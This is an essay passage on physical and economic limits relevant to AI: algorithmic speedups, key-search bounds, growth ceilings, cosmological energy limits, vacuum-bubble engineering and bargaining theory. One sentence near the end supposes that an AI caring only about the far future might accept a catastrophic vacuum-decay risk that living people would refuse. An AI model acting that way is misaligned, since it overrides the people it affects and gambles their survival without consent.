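The range of problems the method applies to matters more than its speed. 3SUM can be converted into the task of finding selected entries in the product of two matrices (grids of numbers). Earlier fast methods computed every entry, while Claude's skips the operations needed only for unwanted ones. Researchers had already shown that many other problems can be converted into the same task, originally as evidence that those problems were hard. The new algorithm therefore slightly speeds up all of them, including finding the shortest routes between every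 pair of points in a network.

For the Fourier transform, AI found a larger gain and proved a limit on further gains. *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (Yao and Liu, 2026) describes a method that takes about n(log n)^0.997 operations, which saves less than 1 percent on a million samples. Later in November, OpenAI proved that about n√(log n) operations are enough (Maier, 2026, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*). On a million samples, this cuts the work by a factor of about 4.5, because the multiplier on n drops from about 20 to about 4.5. OpenAI also proved that no method can do better than n√(log n), apart from constant factors and extremely slow-growing ones.

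This floor applies to exact transforms built from weighted sums, in a model that ignores the time it takes to move data. Real programs spend most of their running time moving data, so Maier expects engineers to keep using the 1965 method.

Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in today's AI models, has a similar history. The textbook method for two grids of numbers with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications. By 2024, mathematicians had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.371. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI reached 2.25 in October 2026 and proved in November that no algorithm can go lower. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims that the true exponent is 2 (Kasanmascheff, *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*), but a computer has checked OpenAI's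 proof.

OpenAI's paper also gives a minimum with no unknown constant. Multiplying two n-by-n grids takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For grids with 10,000 rows, that minimum is 500 million, compared with a trillion multiplications for the textbook method. So at that size, even a superintelligence could improve on the textbook count by at most a factor of 2,000.

But the floor applies only to computing an exact matrix product. People usually want the product as a step toward something else, such as a translation or a weather forecast, and a smaller model might produce one just as good with fewer multiplications.

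Proofs of the minimum computation a task requires are also rare. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that the researchers Or Zamir and Ryan Williams found another such result in OpenAI's matrix paper. It shows that the number of logic gates needed to check a list for duplicates must grow faster than the list. For general circuits, the minimums previously proved for comparable problems had grown only in proportion to the input. So for most tasks, nobody knows how much room for improvement is left.

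### Searching 500 bits

Some tasks look impossible for any computer. In *The Whole Universe Can't Search 500 Bits*, Omohundro (2014) used Lloyd's upper estimate that the visible universe could have performed 10¹²² operations since the Big Bang. A string of 500 bits has 2⁵⁰⁰ possible values, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. At one operation per value, 10¹²² operations would cover only about one in 3 × 10²⁸ of them. Omohundro concluded that a 500-bit key would be safe from any superintelligence that had to try the keys one by one.

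He applied this even to a universe working as one huge quantum computer, which goes too far. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm lets a quantum computer find one string among N in about √N steps. For 500 bits that is about 10⁷⁵ steps, well within Lloyd's total. By the same count, a key would need a little over 810 bits for a quantum search to exceed that total.

A problem with a huge number of possible answers can still be easy to solve. A hundred numbered cards can be arranged in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways, more than there are 500-bit strings, yet a computer can sort them with fewer than 600 comparisons, because each well-chosen comparison rules out about half of the remaining arrangements. Since a comparison has only two outcomes, no method that relies on comparisons can guarantee to sort the cards with fewer than 525.

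Aaronson made the same point about evolution in a passage reprinted in DeLong's *Scott Aaronson* (2019). The commentator David Gelernter had argued that evolution could not have found useful proteins, because a random sequence has at most a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of being useful and only about 10⁴⁰ organisms have ever lived. Aaronson replied that the same reasoning would have ruled out the efficient algorithms that exist for maximum matching, the problem of making as many compatible pairs as possible, such as workers and jobs.

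Intelligence helps when a failed attempt gives a clue about where to look next. A good cipher is designed to give no such clue, so a key with one wrong bit is as useless as a key with every bit wrong. Mathematicians have proved that if a computer can only test keys, then no matter how intelligent it is, an ordinary machine has to try about half of them on average and a quantum machine can't do much better than Grover's algorithm.

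But Omohundro's calculation covers only exhaustive search, and nobody has proved that the ciphers in everyday use leave an attacker with nothing better than testing keys. Attackers also have other options, as the pseudonymous writer Gwern points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Intelligence agencies have intercepted computers in the mail, planted weaknesses in software and stolen keys.

### A faster algorithm that nobody can use

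Some problems fall between sorting and code-breaking, with some structure but no known shortcut that works quickly every time. The best-known is 3-SAT, which asks whether yes-or-no values for n variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT in the worst case grows exponentially with n. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) covered it two days later on their blog, *Computational Complexity*. Anthropic also published its own refutation. Aaronson (2026) gives the new running time as roughly exp(n/√(log n)).

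This would be an enormous gain if constant factors didn't matter. Trying every combination for 500 variables takes 2⁵⁰⁰ steps, while 2^(n/√(log n)) is about 2¹⁶⁷. But the constants are in the exponent, so they greatly affect the number of steps. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a problem must be before Anthropic's method overtakes the best older ones. For counting solutions when there are as many conditions as variables, the problem needs about 2⁴²⁰ conditions, or 10¹²⁶, even after Majdoddin's improvements. Lloyd estimated that the matter in the observable universe could store only about 10⁹⁰ bits, so nobody could write such a problem down.

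Better constants alone won't fix this, because Majdoddin showed that no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can beat the older methods on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose the hypothesis, said he expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone. Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis, thought the result might make much more efficient computing possible.

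The theoretical barrier has also moved only slightly. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes going back to a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem in about 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms don't violate it, and many results that relied on the refuted hypothesis survive with slightly smaller exponents. But the weaker hypothesis is still a conjecture, and an AI could refute it too.

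In practice, people often get round hard problems by accepting an approximate answer. Gwern gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. It is as hard in the worst case as 3-SAT, yet researchers have found the exact answer for a set of 85,900 cities, and a route within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible for 1.9 million. Engineers can also change the problem, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor for a robot that is bad at finding its way.

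### Better recipes for the same materials

The barcodes are an improvement in design, and better designs can get more out of materials and energy, much as better algorithms get more out of computation. Romer, the economist who called ideas nonrival, compared economic growth to cooking. People who keep cooking more of the same dish eventually run out of ingredients, but a better recipe makes something more valuable from the same ingredients. For example, people once used iron oxide as a pigment for cave paintings and later used it in magnetic tape to record music.

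Premise 4, that a superintelligence can only redirect existing energy and matter, doesn't rule out gains from better algorithms and designs. A new recipe only rearranges existing matter, yet all of its benefit comes from doing so.

There are far too many possible recipes for materials to test them all. There are 17 trillion ways to choose 10 of about 100 chemical elements, even before choosing amounts or temperatures. Testing each combination once, at a thousand tests a day, would take 47 million years. But similar recipes often give similar materials, so an AI could use each result, including the failures, to predict others and skip most of the remaining tests.

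Individual designs have limits as well. An LED lamp gives as much light as an old filament bulb with about a seventh of the power. The best ones already turn more than half of their electricity into light, so no future lamp can be twice as efficient. After that, value can keep growing only if people find new things to want and make, rather than better versions of the same thing.

### Must growth in value end?

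Hanson and others have argued that this can't go on for very long. *The future of growth* (Vinding, 2017) quotes a calculation by Hanson that starts with ten billion people and an economy that doubles every 15 years. After 3,000 years, every atom in the galaxy would have to support the equivalent of one person at today's standard of living. After 10,000 years, each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people.

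Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI and the long-term future, made a similar argument in *This Can't Go On* (2021) using slower growth. If the economy grew 2 percent a year for 8,200 years, it would be 1.02⁸²⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁷⁰, times its present size. The galaxy has about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each one would have to support about three economies as large as today's. The galaxy is also too large for anyone to reach most of those atoms in 8,200 years.

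With AI, the economy could reach the ceiling much sooner. Hanson extrapolated from earlier jumps in the growth rate and suggested that the economy might one day double about every 15 days. At that rate, the 200 doublings that would take 3,000 years at today's pace would take about eight years.

Vinding considered the objection that past predictions of limits to growth were wrong. He replied that those predictions relied on doubtful assumptions about food and resources, while the limits he discussed rely on well-tested physics. That is a good defence of limits on energy and computing, but no law of physics sets how much an atom can be worth. Vinding accepted that the step from physical limits to economic ones was open to question.

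If a civilization has a finite supply of free energy, it can perform only a finite number of operations, and its finite store of matter can be in only a finite number of distinguishable states. Its history can therefore go in only finitely many ways, and on any fixed scale of value, one of them must be the best or tied for best. So there is a limit on value, but this argument doesn't establish how high it is. The number of possible arrangements is vastly larger than 10⁷⁰.

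A rougher estimate comes from counting people. A human body has about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, so the whole galaxy has enough atoms for about 1.4 × 10⁴² bodies. With that many people, an economy 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size would require each person to be about 2 × 10³⁸ times as rich as the average person today. Minds that ran on computers might need fewer atoms, but each would still need more than one.

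Being 2 × 10³⁸ times as rich means about 127 doublings of income. Hanson put today's average income at about twenty times subsistence, which is between four and five doublings. Economists often assume that each doubling adds about the same amount to a person's well-being. On that assumption, the future person would need 127 further improvements in well-being, each as large as the step from half of today's income to all of it, though their well-being would not have to be 10³⁸ times as great. Improvement on that scale is hard to believe, but this doesn't prove it impossible.

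Prices also suggest a limit on growth, at least when growth is measured by how much metal the economy could buy. Suppose the supply and price of metal and energy stayed the same while the value of everything else kept growing. Eventually one person could buy the entire supply with a tiny part of a year's income. Long before that, other people who needed metal and energy would bid the price up. So if matter stays scarce and necessary, the economy can't grow forever by this measure, though what people make from the metal could still get better.

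Value per atom therefore probably has a limit, and growth at 2 percent a year would probably reach it in less than 8,200 years. But the limit could be many human lifetimes away. At 2 percent a year, everyone's income would take 350 years to double ten times, which would make people about a thousand times as rich.

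## Does cosmology fix the total?

Every limit so far assumes that the free energy within reach is finite. Gurses derived limits from physics as known in 2026, including a cosmological constant, and noted that a discovery could change them. The cosmological constant, the simplest form of dark energy, is a constant energy density of empty space that speeds up cosmic expansion. If dark energy isn't constant, the total free energy within reach may have no limit.

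Forecasts of the universe's future have changed several times in a century, as Adam Brown, the physicist who studied black hole mining, recounted in Patel's interview *Adam Brown*. A hundred years ago, physicists thought the universe was static. Then Edwin Hubble and others found that distant galaxies were moving away. For decades, cosmologists debated whether gravity would pull everything back together in a "Big Crunch" or only slow the expansion. Prospect's *The science of eternity* describes how forecasters came to favour endless expansion over the Big Crunch, with matter growing ever colder and thinner.

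### Dyson's scheme for endless thought

In 1979 Freeman Dyson asked whether a civilization could think forever on a finite store of energy, and concluded that it could if the universe kept cooling.

The scheme works because erasing a bit takes less energy in the cold. Suppose a civilization with an energy store E uses half of it, hibernates until the sky is half as warm, uses half of what remains, and so on. Its total energy use is

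E/2 + E/4 + E/8 + … = E

so the store never runs out. Each active period has half as much energy as the one before, but each erasure also costs half as much, so every period allows the same number of erasures. Over infinitely many periods, the number of erasures is infinite.

Dyson's own version lowers the temperature smoothly. He assumed that a creature running at a lower temperature would think proportionally more slowly, without noticing any difference. Its thoughts would be both slower and cheaper, so its waste heat would fall with the square of the temperature. But the most heat that a given number of electrons can radiate falls with the cube of the temperature, so a cold enough creature couldn't get rid of its heat while thinking continuously. Dyson's remedy was to let it sleep while its radiator kept working. If the temperature and the fraction of time spent awake both fall as t^(−3/8),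 then

total thought ∝ ∫ t^(−3/4) dt, which grows without limit as t^(1/4)

total energy ∝ ∫ t^(−9/8) dt, which stays finite

Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity would need a total of 6 × 10³⁰ joules, only a few hours of the Sun's output. The scheme would be extremely slow, because doubling the total amount of thought would take 16 times as long. A digital memory made from a finite number of atoms would also fill up. Dyson suggested storing information in quantities such as the angle between two stars, which a civilization could measure to more and more digits as the universe expanded.

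### The bound in an accelerating universe

In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion is accelerating. If a cosmological constant is the cause, the temperature can't fall forever. The event horizon, beyond which nothing sent out today can ever arrive, should give off a faint glow, much as a black hole does. Its temperature is

T = ħH/2πk

where H is the expansion rate. Today's rate gives about 2.8 × 10⁻³⁰ K, and the somewhat lower rate at which the expansion would settle gives about 2.3 × 10⁻³⁰ K.

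Ćirković and Radujkov, in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, concluded that Dyson's scheme fails because of this minimum. Once the sky stops cooling, each erasure needs at least a fixed amount of energy, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of erasures.

Krauss and Starkman calculated the most energy that anyone could collect. They imagined a shell of self-copying machines that spreads outwards at nearly the speed of light, turns the matter it meets into radiation and beams the energy home. The machines could convert the matter by making tiny black holes, which would evaporate almost at once.

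The beam has to return before the expansion of space makes that impossible, so the machines can collect only from matter within half the distance to the horizon. That region holds an eighth of the volume inside the horizon. The radiation also loses energy as space stretches it. Krauss and Starkman put the average share that arrives at an eighth, which leaves 1/64 of the matter's energy. (Averaging their formula for the loss gives a little over a third instead, which would roughly triple the result.) With matter at 30 percent of the universe's energy, the machines collect a total of about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. Erasing a bit at the minimum temperature takes about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules, and dividing the total by this gives their limit of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits.

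The calculation generously counts dark matter as fuel, though nobody knows how to collect it. Ordinary matter alone would give about a sixth of the total. Krauss and Starkman also treated the expansion as purely exponential, which lowers the estimate, and a partial correction roughly doubles the energy. Neither change makes much difference to a number with 120 zeros.

Two other assumptions matter more. The first is that processing each bit uses at least kT ln 2 of energy. Reversible computing could avoid most of that energy use, though correcting errors would still require some. The second is that dark energy stays constant forever.

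The bound is also very distant. By Ćirković and Radujkov's formula, a computer that turned the whole solar system into energy and ran at the temperature of today's sky would process about 7 × 10⁶⁹ bits, some 10⁵⁰ times fewer than the bound. Exponential growth would still reach the bound quickly. Krauss and Starkman estimated that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, could not continue for more than 600 years, or 400 doublings at 18 months each.

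### If dark energy weakens

Cosmologists describe dark energy by a number w, its pressure divided by its energy density. A cosmological constant has w = −1. Dark energy thins out as space expands if w is above −1 and grows denser if w is below −1, in which case physicists call it phantom energy.

In *Landauer erasure and horizon information in an expanding universe*, Vakili (2026) calculated how the minimum heat needed to erase a bit depends on w, assuming the surroundings are at the horizon's temperature. This heat is proportional to the expansion rate. It settles at a fixed value under a cosmological constant, but falls as 1/t if w stays fixed at any value above −1. The horizon's temperature would then have no minimum, and Dyson's scheme might work again.

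Dark energy could weaken enough to remove the minimum temperature and still leave most galaxies out of reach. An event horizon remains as long as the expansion accelerates, because the distance that light can still cover stays finite. The expansion accelerates if dark energy dominates and w is below −1/3.

If the acceleration ended and matter dominated again, the universe would expand in proportion to t^(2/3), where t is time. The distance light can cover, with the expansion factored out, would then grow as t^(1/3) without limit, so a traveller with enough time could reach any galaxy. The volume within reach grows as the cube of that distance, which is proportional to t. The supply of resources would therefore be unlimited, but it would become reachable only at a steady rate, far too slowly to sustain exponential growth.

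| Behaviour of dark energy | Matter within reach | Lowest temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | Finite | About 2 × 10⁻³⁰ K |
| Weakens, but expansion keeps accelerating | Finite | Falls towards zero |
| Weakens until acceleration ends for good | Grows without limit | Falls towards zero |
| Strengthens | Finite, and less than if constant | Rises |

In the last case, Krauss and Starkman's bound becomes much tighter. Because the horizon would get warmer, a civilization would do better to compute early, wherever the matter was, than to send the energy home first. For w = −1.2, they found that computing on site could be up to 10¹⁰ times as efficient.

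### The DESI results

The best evidence that dark energy might be weakening comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart, now about 500 million light-years. Astronomers use this distance as a ruler, and its apparent size at different distances from Earth shows how fast space has expanded.

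Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *DESI DR2 Results II*, measured the universe's expansion using more than 14 million galaxies and quasars (the bright centres of distant galaxies). A cosmological constant fits these data well on their own, but the values it requires for the universe's basic properties differ slightly from those that fit the cosmic microwave background. The disagreement is 2.3σ, which means that chance alone would produce one at least that large about once in 50 tries. Chance would produce a 5σ disagreement, the usual standard for a discovery, less than once in a million tries.

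The fit improves if w can change as the universe grows:

w(a) = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

Here w₀ is today's value and wₐ measures the change. Abdul Karim and colleagues found that the DESI and microwave data together favour this model over a cosmological constant at 3.1σ. Adding data on supernovae, exploding stars whose brightness shows their distance, gives between 2.8σ and 4.2σ, depending on the supernova sample. The sample that gives 4.2σ puts w₀ at about −0.75 and wₐ at about −0.86. In that fit, dark energy grew denser until roughly four billion years ago and has been thinning since.

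The case has since weakened. Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, report that recalibrating the supernovae reduced the strongest signal from 4.2σ to 3.2σ, while revising another sample reduced its signal from 3.8σ to 3.4σ. A 3.2σ signal corresponds to odds of only about 5 to 1 in favour of dark energy that changes over time, because a more flexible model can fit almost any data slightly better. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy*, tried five formulas for the change in w with three supernova samples and got signals from 2.1σ to 3.7σ.

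Lahav and Shah, both members of the DESI collaboration, judged the case for changing dark energy "Not Proven". Measurements of neutrinos, very light particles that affect the expansion, favour dark energy that changes over time. With a cosmological constant, the cosmological data imply that the masses of the three types of neutrino add up to less than 0.048 electronvolts, but laboratory experiments put the sum above 0.058. Letting dark energy change removes the conflict. However, the best fit requires w to have been below −1 in the past, which the simplest theories of dark energy don't allow.

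Opinion remained divided in November 2026. Final results from the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project, also don't quite fit the leading theory (*What Makes Up the Cosmos?*, Quanta Magazine, 2026). Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, said she was very convinced the universe may be expanding differently than expected (Schilling, *Dark energy could be fading*, 2026). But *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (García-García, Ferreira and Wolf, 2026) found that the evidence depends on which data and starting assumptions researchers choose.

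DESI's full five-year analysis, covering 47 million objects, should appear in 2027, according to Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*. Lahav and Shah doubt that the analysis will reach 5σ without better supernova data. They expect the new Rubin Observatory in Chile to find about a hundred times as many supernovae as astronomers have observed so far. Three years of Rubin observations would probably be enough for a discovery if the best-fitting values don't change.

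### From the data to the far future

Lahav and Shah also worked out what would happen if the changing-w formula held indefinitely. In about six billion years, matter would dominate again. The universe would keep expanding, but the expansion would steadily slow instead of accelerating as it does now. There would be no event horizon and no minimum temperature, so neither would limit the total.

But this conclusion depends on extending the formula far beyond the data. Cosmologists chose it to summarize the past, when a was between 0 and 1. With Lahav and Shah's rounded values, w passes 1 once distances have roughly tripled and then rises forever. In the simplest theories, dark energy is a field that slowly rolls down a slope of potential energy, and w can't exceed 1 if that energy stays positive. So in these theories the formula has to fail at some point.

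García-García and colleagues explain why better measurements may not solve the problem. In such theories, the field has moved only a short way over cosmic history, so the data cover only a small piece of the slope, and very different slopes look the same over that piece. The field's energy might settle at a positive value, which would act as a new cosmological constant and restore a finite limit. It might instead approach zero, which would remove the limit, or become negative, which would eventually make the universe collapse. So even a 5σ discovery that dark energy has weakened would not establish that the total is unlimited.

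Schilling calls a Big Crunch a "remote possibility", and Lahav and Shah found that current data don't favour the models that lead to one. Dyson calculated that thinking forever in a collapsing universe would take infinite energy, because each thought would take more energy as the universe heated up. But Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, argued that the collapse itself would supply unlimited energy. He also argued that the laws of physics require the universe to collapse and life to survive until the end, which goes far beyond what the data support.

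### Energy in an expanding universe

Noosphere89 argued that the world is zero-sum by applying the first law of thermodynamics to the whole accessible universe. The first law doesn't hold in its usual form at that scale.

Energy stays constant when the laws and the setting of an experiment don't change with time. That is true in a laboratory, and in any small region the books still balance, because energy leaving one place turns up next door. But the geometry of an expanding universe changes with time, so general relativity doesn't guarantee a constant total. Consider a region that grows along with space. If its contents have pressure P, their energy changes by dE = −P dV as the volume grows, which means that

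E ∝ a^(−3w)

For ordinary matter, w is about 0 and the energy in the region stays the same. For light, w is 1/3, so the energy halves when distances double, which is why the radiation beamed home in Krauss and Starkman's scheme arrives weakened. For a cosmological constant, w is −1, so the energy grows eightfold when distances double.

In a steam engine, expanding steam loses energy to the piston. The expanding universe has no piston to receive the energy, and Adam Brown told Patel that at the global level energy "is simply not conserved". Some physicists instead count gravity as negative energy that offsets the rest. Tipler does this and gets a total of exactly zero for any closed universe, at all times. On this view the total is fixed, but it doesn't limit how much energy people can use, because gravitational energy can become more negative while the usable part grows.

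Neither view makes the extra dark energy useful. It is the same everywhere, so it can't flow from one place to another and drive an engine. Ćirković and Radujkov left it out of their energy budget for this reason. We can't use the first law to prove that the accessible total is fixed, but we also can't get usable energy from the expansion without a way to make it do work.

### Drawing work from the expansion

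In *Mining Energy in an Expanding Universe* (1995), the astronomer Edward Harrison described a way to extract energy from the expansion of space. *The Ultimate Free Lunch*, by Folger, traces the idea to a letter from a retired chemistry professor, Charles Leffert, who asked what would happen to two distant bodies joined by a string. Harrison imagined a winch on the larger body with a line running to a smaller one light-years away. As space expands, the smaller body recedes and pulls out the line, turning the winch, which could drive a generator. Harrison argued that this energy had not existed in any identifiable form before and that, in general, energy is not conserved on the cosmic scale.

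The astronomer Martin Rees objected that taking this energy from the expansion would slow it, as a cart slows the horse that pulls it. Harrison replied that, by his calculations, tying more bodies together would speed the expansion up.

Whichever of them is right, the winch has a limit. A contributor to the online discussion *Energy extraction from universe expansion?* points out that one mass on a tether can't supply infinite energy. With a cosmological constant and little else, a body of mass m held at distance r has an energy, as measured at the winch, of

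mc² √(1 − H²r²/c²)

This falls from mc² near the winch to zero at the horizon. However long the line, the body can do at most mc² of work, the same amount that converting it entirely into energy would release. Since only a finite number of bodies lie within the horizon, the total is finite too. In this kind of accelerating universe, Harrison's winch is another way to use matter's rest energy, and it doesn't raise the maximum.

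It would also be a poor generator. One kilogram held a million light-years away in empty space would pull on the line with about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ newtons, roughly the weight of three bacteria on Earth. Harrison ignored the weight of the line, a common simplification in thought experiments, but any real line would be enormously heavier than the kilogram.

### Changing the cosmological constant

If the cosmological constant really is constant, the free energy in our future is finite. Adam Brown told Patel that if the constant fell towards zero, the supply could be unbounded, and that our distant descendants might try to lower it.

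The proposal depends on what physicists call a vacuum, a state of empty space in which the underlying fields have settled at a low point of energy. There may be many vacuums, each with its own cosmological constant and strengths for the basic forces. Brown compared them to the phases of water. Vapour in a cloud can stay vapour even when liquid water would have less energy, because the first droplets are difficult to form. Cloud seeding helps them form. Similarly, someone might create a small bubble of a lower-energy vacuum and let it grow.

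The bubble would have to start out large enough. Creating its wall takes energy in proportion to the surface area, while the lower-energy space inside saves energy in proportion to the volume. If σ is the wall's energy per square metre and ε is the energy saved per cubic metre, the cost of a bubble of radius R is

4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε

A bubble shrinks and disappears if its radius is smaller than 2σ/ε, where σ is the wall's energy per square metre and ε is the energy released per cubic metre inside. A larger bubble keeps growing. Removing the cosmological constant would release only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules per cubic metre, so even with a wall of one joule per square metre, the bubble would need a radius of more than three million kilometres, about nine times the distance to the Moon. This estimate ignores gravity, and nobody knows what σ would be. But Brown expected the equipment to look something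 like a particle accelerator, so σ would have to be extremely small for the plan to work.

The plan also depends on unconfirmed physics. Other vacuums would have to exist, as some theories of quantum gravity suggest, and one would need a smaller cosmological constant but otherwise nearly the same laws as ours. Engineers would then have to reach that vacuum and no other, without concentrating enough energy to form a black hole. Brown considered this much harder than building a Dyson swarm, though consistent with the known laws of physics. When Patel asked whether our own Big Bang began as such a bubble, Brown put the chance at about 50 percent. That figure doesn't apply to the much more demanding idea that someone could deliberately make a bubble with chosen properties.

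A mistake would be catastrophic. The bubble would expand at nearly the speed of light, so there would be almost no warning. According to Brown, most of the possible vacuums seem completely inhospitable to any intelligence. A small change in the strength of electromagnetism could make the chemistry of life impossible, and a negative cosmological constant would make the space inside the bubble collapse. Returning to the old vacuum would be much harder than leaving it, because it has more energy.

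Nobody in the bubble's path could refuse to take part. Success would enlarge the supply for everyone the bubble reached, but failure would destroy everything they had, including the energy that a finite universe would still have offered. An AI that cared only about the very long run might accept a risk that people alive at the time would not. Brown expected the question not to matter for tens of billions of years, so there would be no reason to hurry.

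### Revisions in both directions

Brown argued that today's forecast may change because earlier ones did. That is fair, but the changes have not all gone in the same direction. Dyson's 1979 result suggested that thought could continue forever, and the discovery of acceleration removed that prospect. DESI's 2025 results partly restored it, and the 2026 recalibration made those results less convincing. If dark energy turned out to be growing stronger, the limit would be tighter than Krauss and Starkman's. This history is a reason to be less certain about the total, but it doesn't show that the true figure is higher.

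The limits also differ in how well physicists have tested them. The second law of thermodynamics and the speed of light limit have held up in more than a century of experiments. The constancy of dark energy is a much newer assumption and is already in some tension with the data. Adam Brown's argument had made Noosphere89 doubt the second law and the speed of light limit, but Brown's plan would change only the cosmological constant. The interview therefore gives a reason to doubt that the cosmic total is finite, but little reason to expect an AI to break the second law.

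Premise 1, that usable energy and matter are finite, is therefore a reasonable inference from the standard model of cosmology, but it hasn't been established for all of the future. The uncertainty hardly matters for the next million years, because almost the same galaxies stay within reach over that time whether dark energy is constant or fading, and the Sun's unused output is the same in either case.

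## Does a fixed total make competition zero-sum?

Suppose dark energy stays constant, so the free energy within reach is finite, and someone has already claimed every unit of it. This is the strongest case for Premise 5, because one party can gain units only if others lose the same number. But the same units can be worth much more to one party than to another, so the gains and losses need not cancel in value.

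### Trading within a fixed total

Suppose two parties, A and B, each hold 50 units of energy near the Sun and 50 in distant galaxies. A values each near unit at 2 and each distant unit at 1, while B has the opposite preference. Each party's holdings are worth 100 + 50, or 150, to that party. If they trade so that A has all the near units and B has all the distant ones, each holds 100 units worth 2 apiece, or 200. Both are better off, although the total amount of energy is the same. Economists call a change that helps someone and harms no one a Pareto improvement.

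A and B might still argue over the terms. A could insist on getting all the near units while keeping 25 of the distant ones, which would give A 225 and leave B with 150, what B had at the start. A and B therefore compete over how to divide the gains from trade, but B can refuse any deal that would leave it worse off.

*Convergence and Compromise*, a paper from the research group Forethought, lists several differences that could lead to such trades. Parties may care about different places, want resources at different times, or accept different amounts of risk. For example, one group might want a much better version of ordinary human life, while another wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it occurs. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other reachable galaxy, both get nearly everything they want.

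Parties who want similar things may have less to trade. In Forethought's example, two people care deeply about worship but honour different gods. Neither can offer the other much, but either could trade with someone who cares mostly about the environment.

### The cost of a fight

Suppose A and B want the same 100 units and could go to war over them. The war would destroy 20 units, the winner would take the other 80, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each would get 40 units on average by fighting, so both would do better to take 50 each without a war.

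The political scientist James Fearon showed that this holds quite generally. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, let p be A's chance of winning and let c(A) and c(B) be the costs of war to each side, as shares of the total. A can expect p − c(A) from a war, and B can expect 1 − p − c(B). Both therefore prefer peace if A's share x satisfies

p − c(A) < x < p + c(B)

The width of this range equals the two sides' combined cost of war. In the example, p is 0.5 and each side's cost is 0.1, so any split that gives A between 40 and 60 units is better for both than fighting.

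The result requires a prize that the parties can divide finely, which is easy with energy. Each side must also value a guaranteed half at least as much as an even chance of everything or nothing.

Within the range, every unit A gains is a unit B loses. But both gain by avoiding the war, so their dealings as a whole are not zero-sum. The peaceful split may still be very unequal. If A had a 90 percent chance of winning, A could expect 72 units from a war and B only 8, so B would accept anything above 8.

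### Drexler's case for sharing a larger total

Even if the physical total is fixed, the usable total could grow enormously, since most sunlight goes uncaptured and today's fuels release very little of their energy. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that the prospect of such growth would weaken the motive to fight. If the total is about to grow a thousandfold, a party that keeps its half becomes 1,000 times as rich. Seizing 90 percent would make it 1,800 times as rich, but trying might start a conflict in which it lost the whole gain.

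Suppose A and B start with 50 units each. When the total grows, A can accept half of it or try to seize 90 percent, and a failed attempt leaves A with its original 50. Whether the attempt is worth the risk depends on how value rises with resources. It may rise logarithmically, so that each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value, or linearly, so that each extra unit does. The table shows how likely success must be before the attempt is worthwhile.

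| Growth of the total | Logarithmic values | Linear values |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 41% | 29% |
| 1,000 times | 92% | 56% |
| 1 million times | 96% | 56% |

With logarithmic values and growth by a factor M, the required chance of success is log M / (log M + log 1.8). It approaches certainty as M grows, because half the total brings more and more doublings, while taking 90 percent instead always adds less than one. For a thousandfold increase, half the total brings about 10 doublings and 90 percent brings about 10.8. With linear values, 90 percent of the total is always worth 1.8 times as much as half, so A will attempt the seizure if the chance of success is above five ninths, or about 56 percent, however large the total becomes.

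So Drexler's argument is strong for parties whose wants level off, but weak for those who always want more. It also requires the parties to decide about the whole expansion at once, as Drexler acknowledged. Suppose the total instead doubles ten times, and A considers only the next doubling at each step. Even if A's values were logarithmic, it would attempt a seizure whenever its chance of success was above 54 percent.

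Some evidence suggests that people's wants level off. Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, cites studies in which well-being rises with the logarithm of income, and argues that this makes sharing and trading easier.

Experiments with real money give Drexler's argument mixed support. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Vallstrom reports that people refuse unfair offers less often when the sum is larger, which fits the idea that nobody wants to destroy a large prize. But in some of these studies, proposers also offered a smaller share when the sum was larger. The share offered also falls with larger sums in the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse. A larger total may therefore make people less willing to fight without making them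 divide it more fairly.

### Values that never level off

Vallstrom suggests that advanced societies may have no incentive to colonize whole galaxies, because the extra resources would do them little good. But parties with linear values could end up with most of the resources. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives two reasons. Once very rich people have satisfied the wants that level off, they put any further spending toward wants that don't. And people with modest wants would choose a small, safe holding near Earth over a large but uncertain one far away, leaving the distant galaxies to those who always want more.

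Trade helps such parties less. If two of them hold equal resources and have linear values, no trade can more than double the value either one gets, because each already gets half the value it would get from owning everything. In the example of near and distant energy, the gain was only a third.

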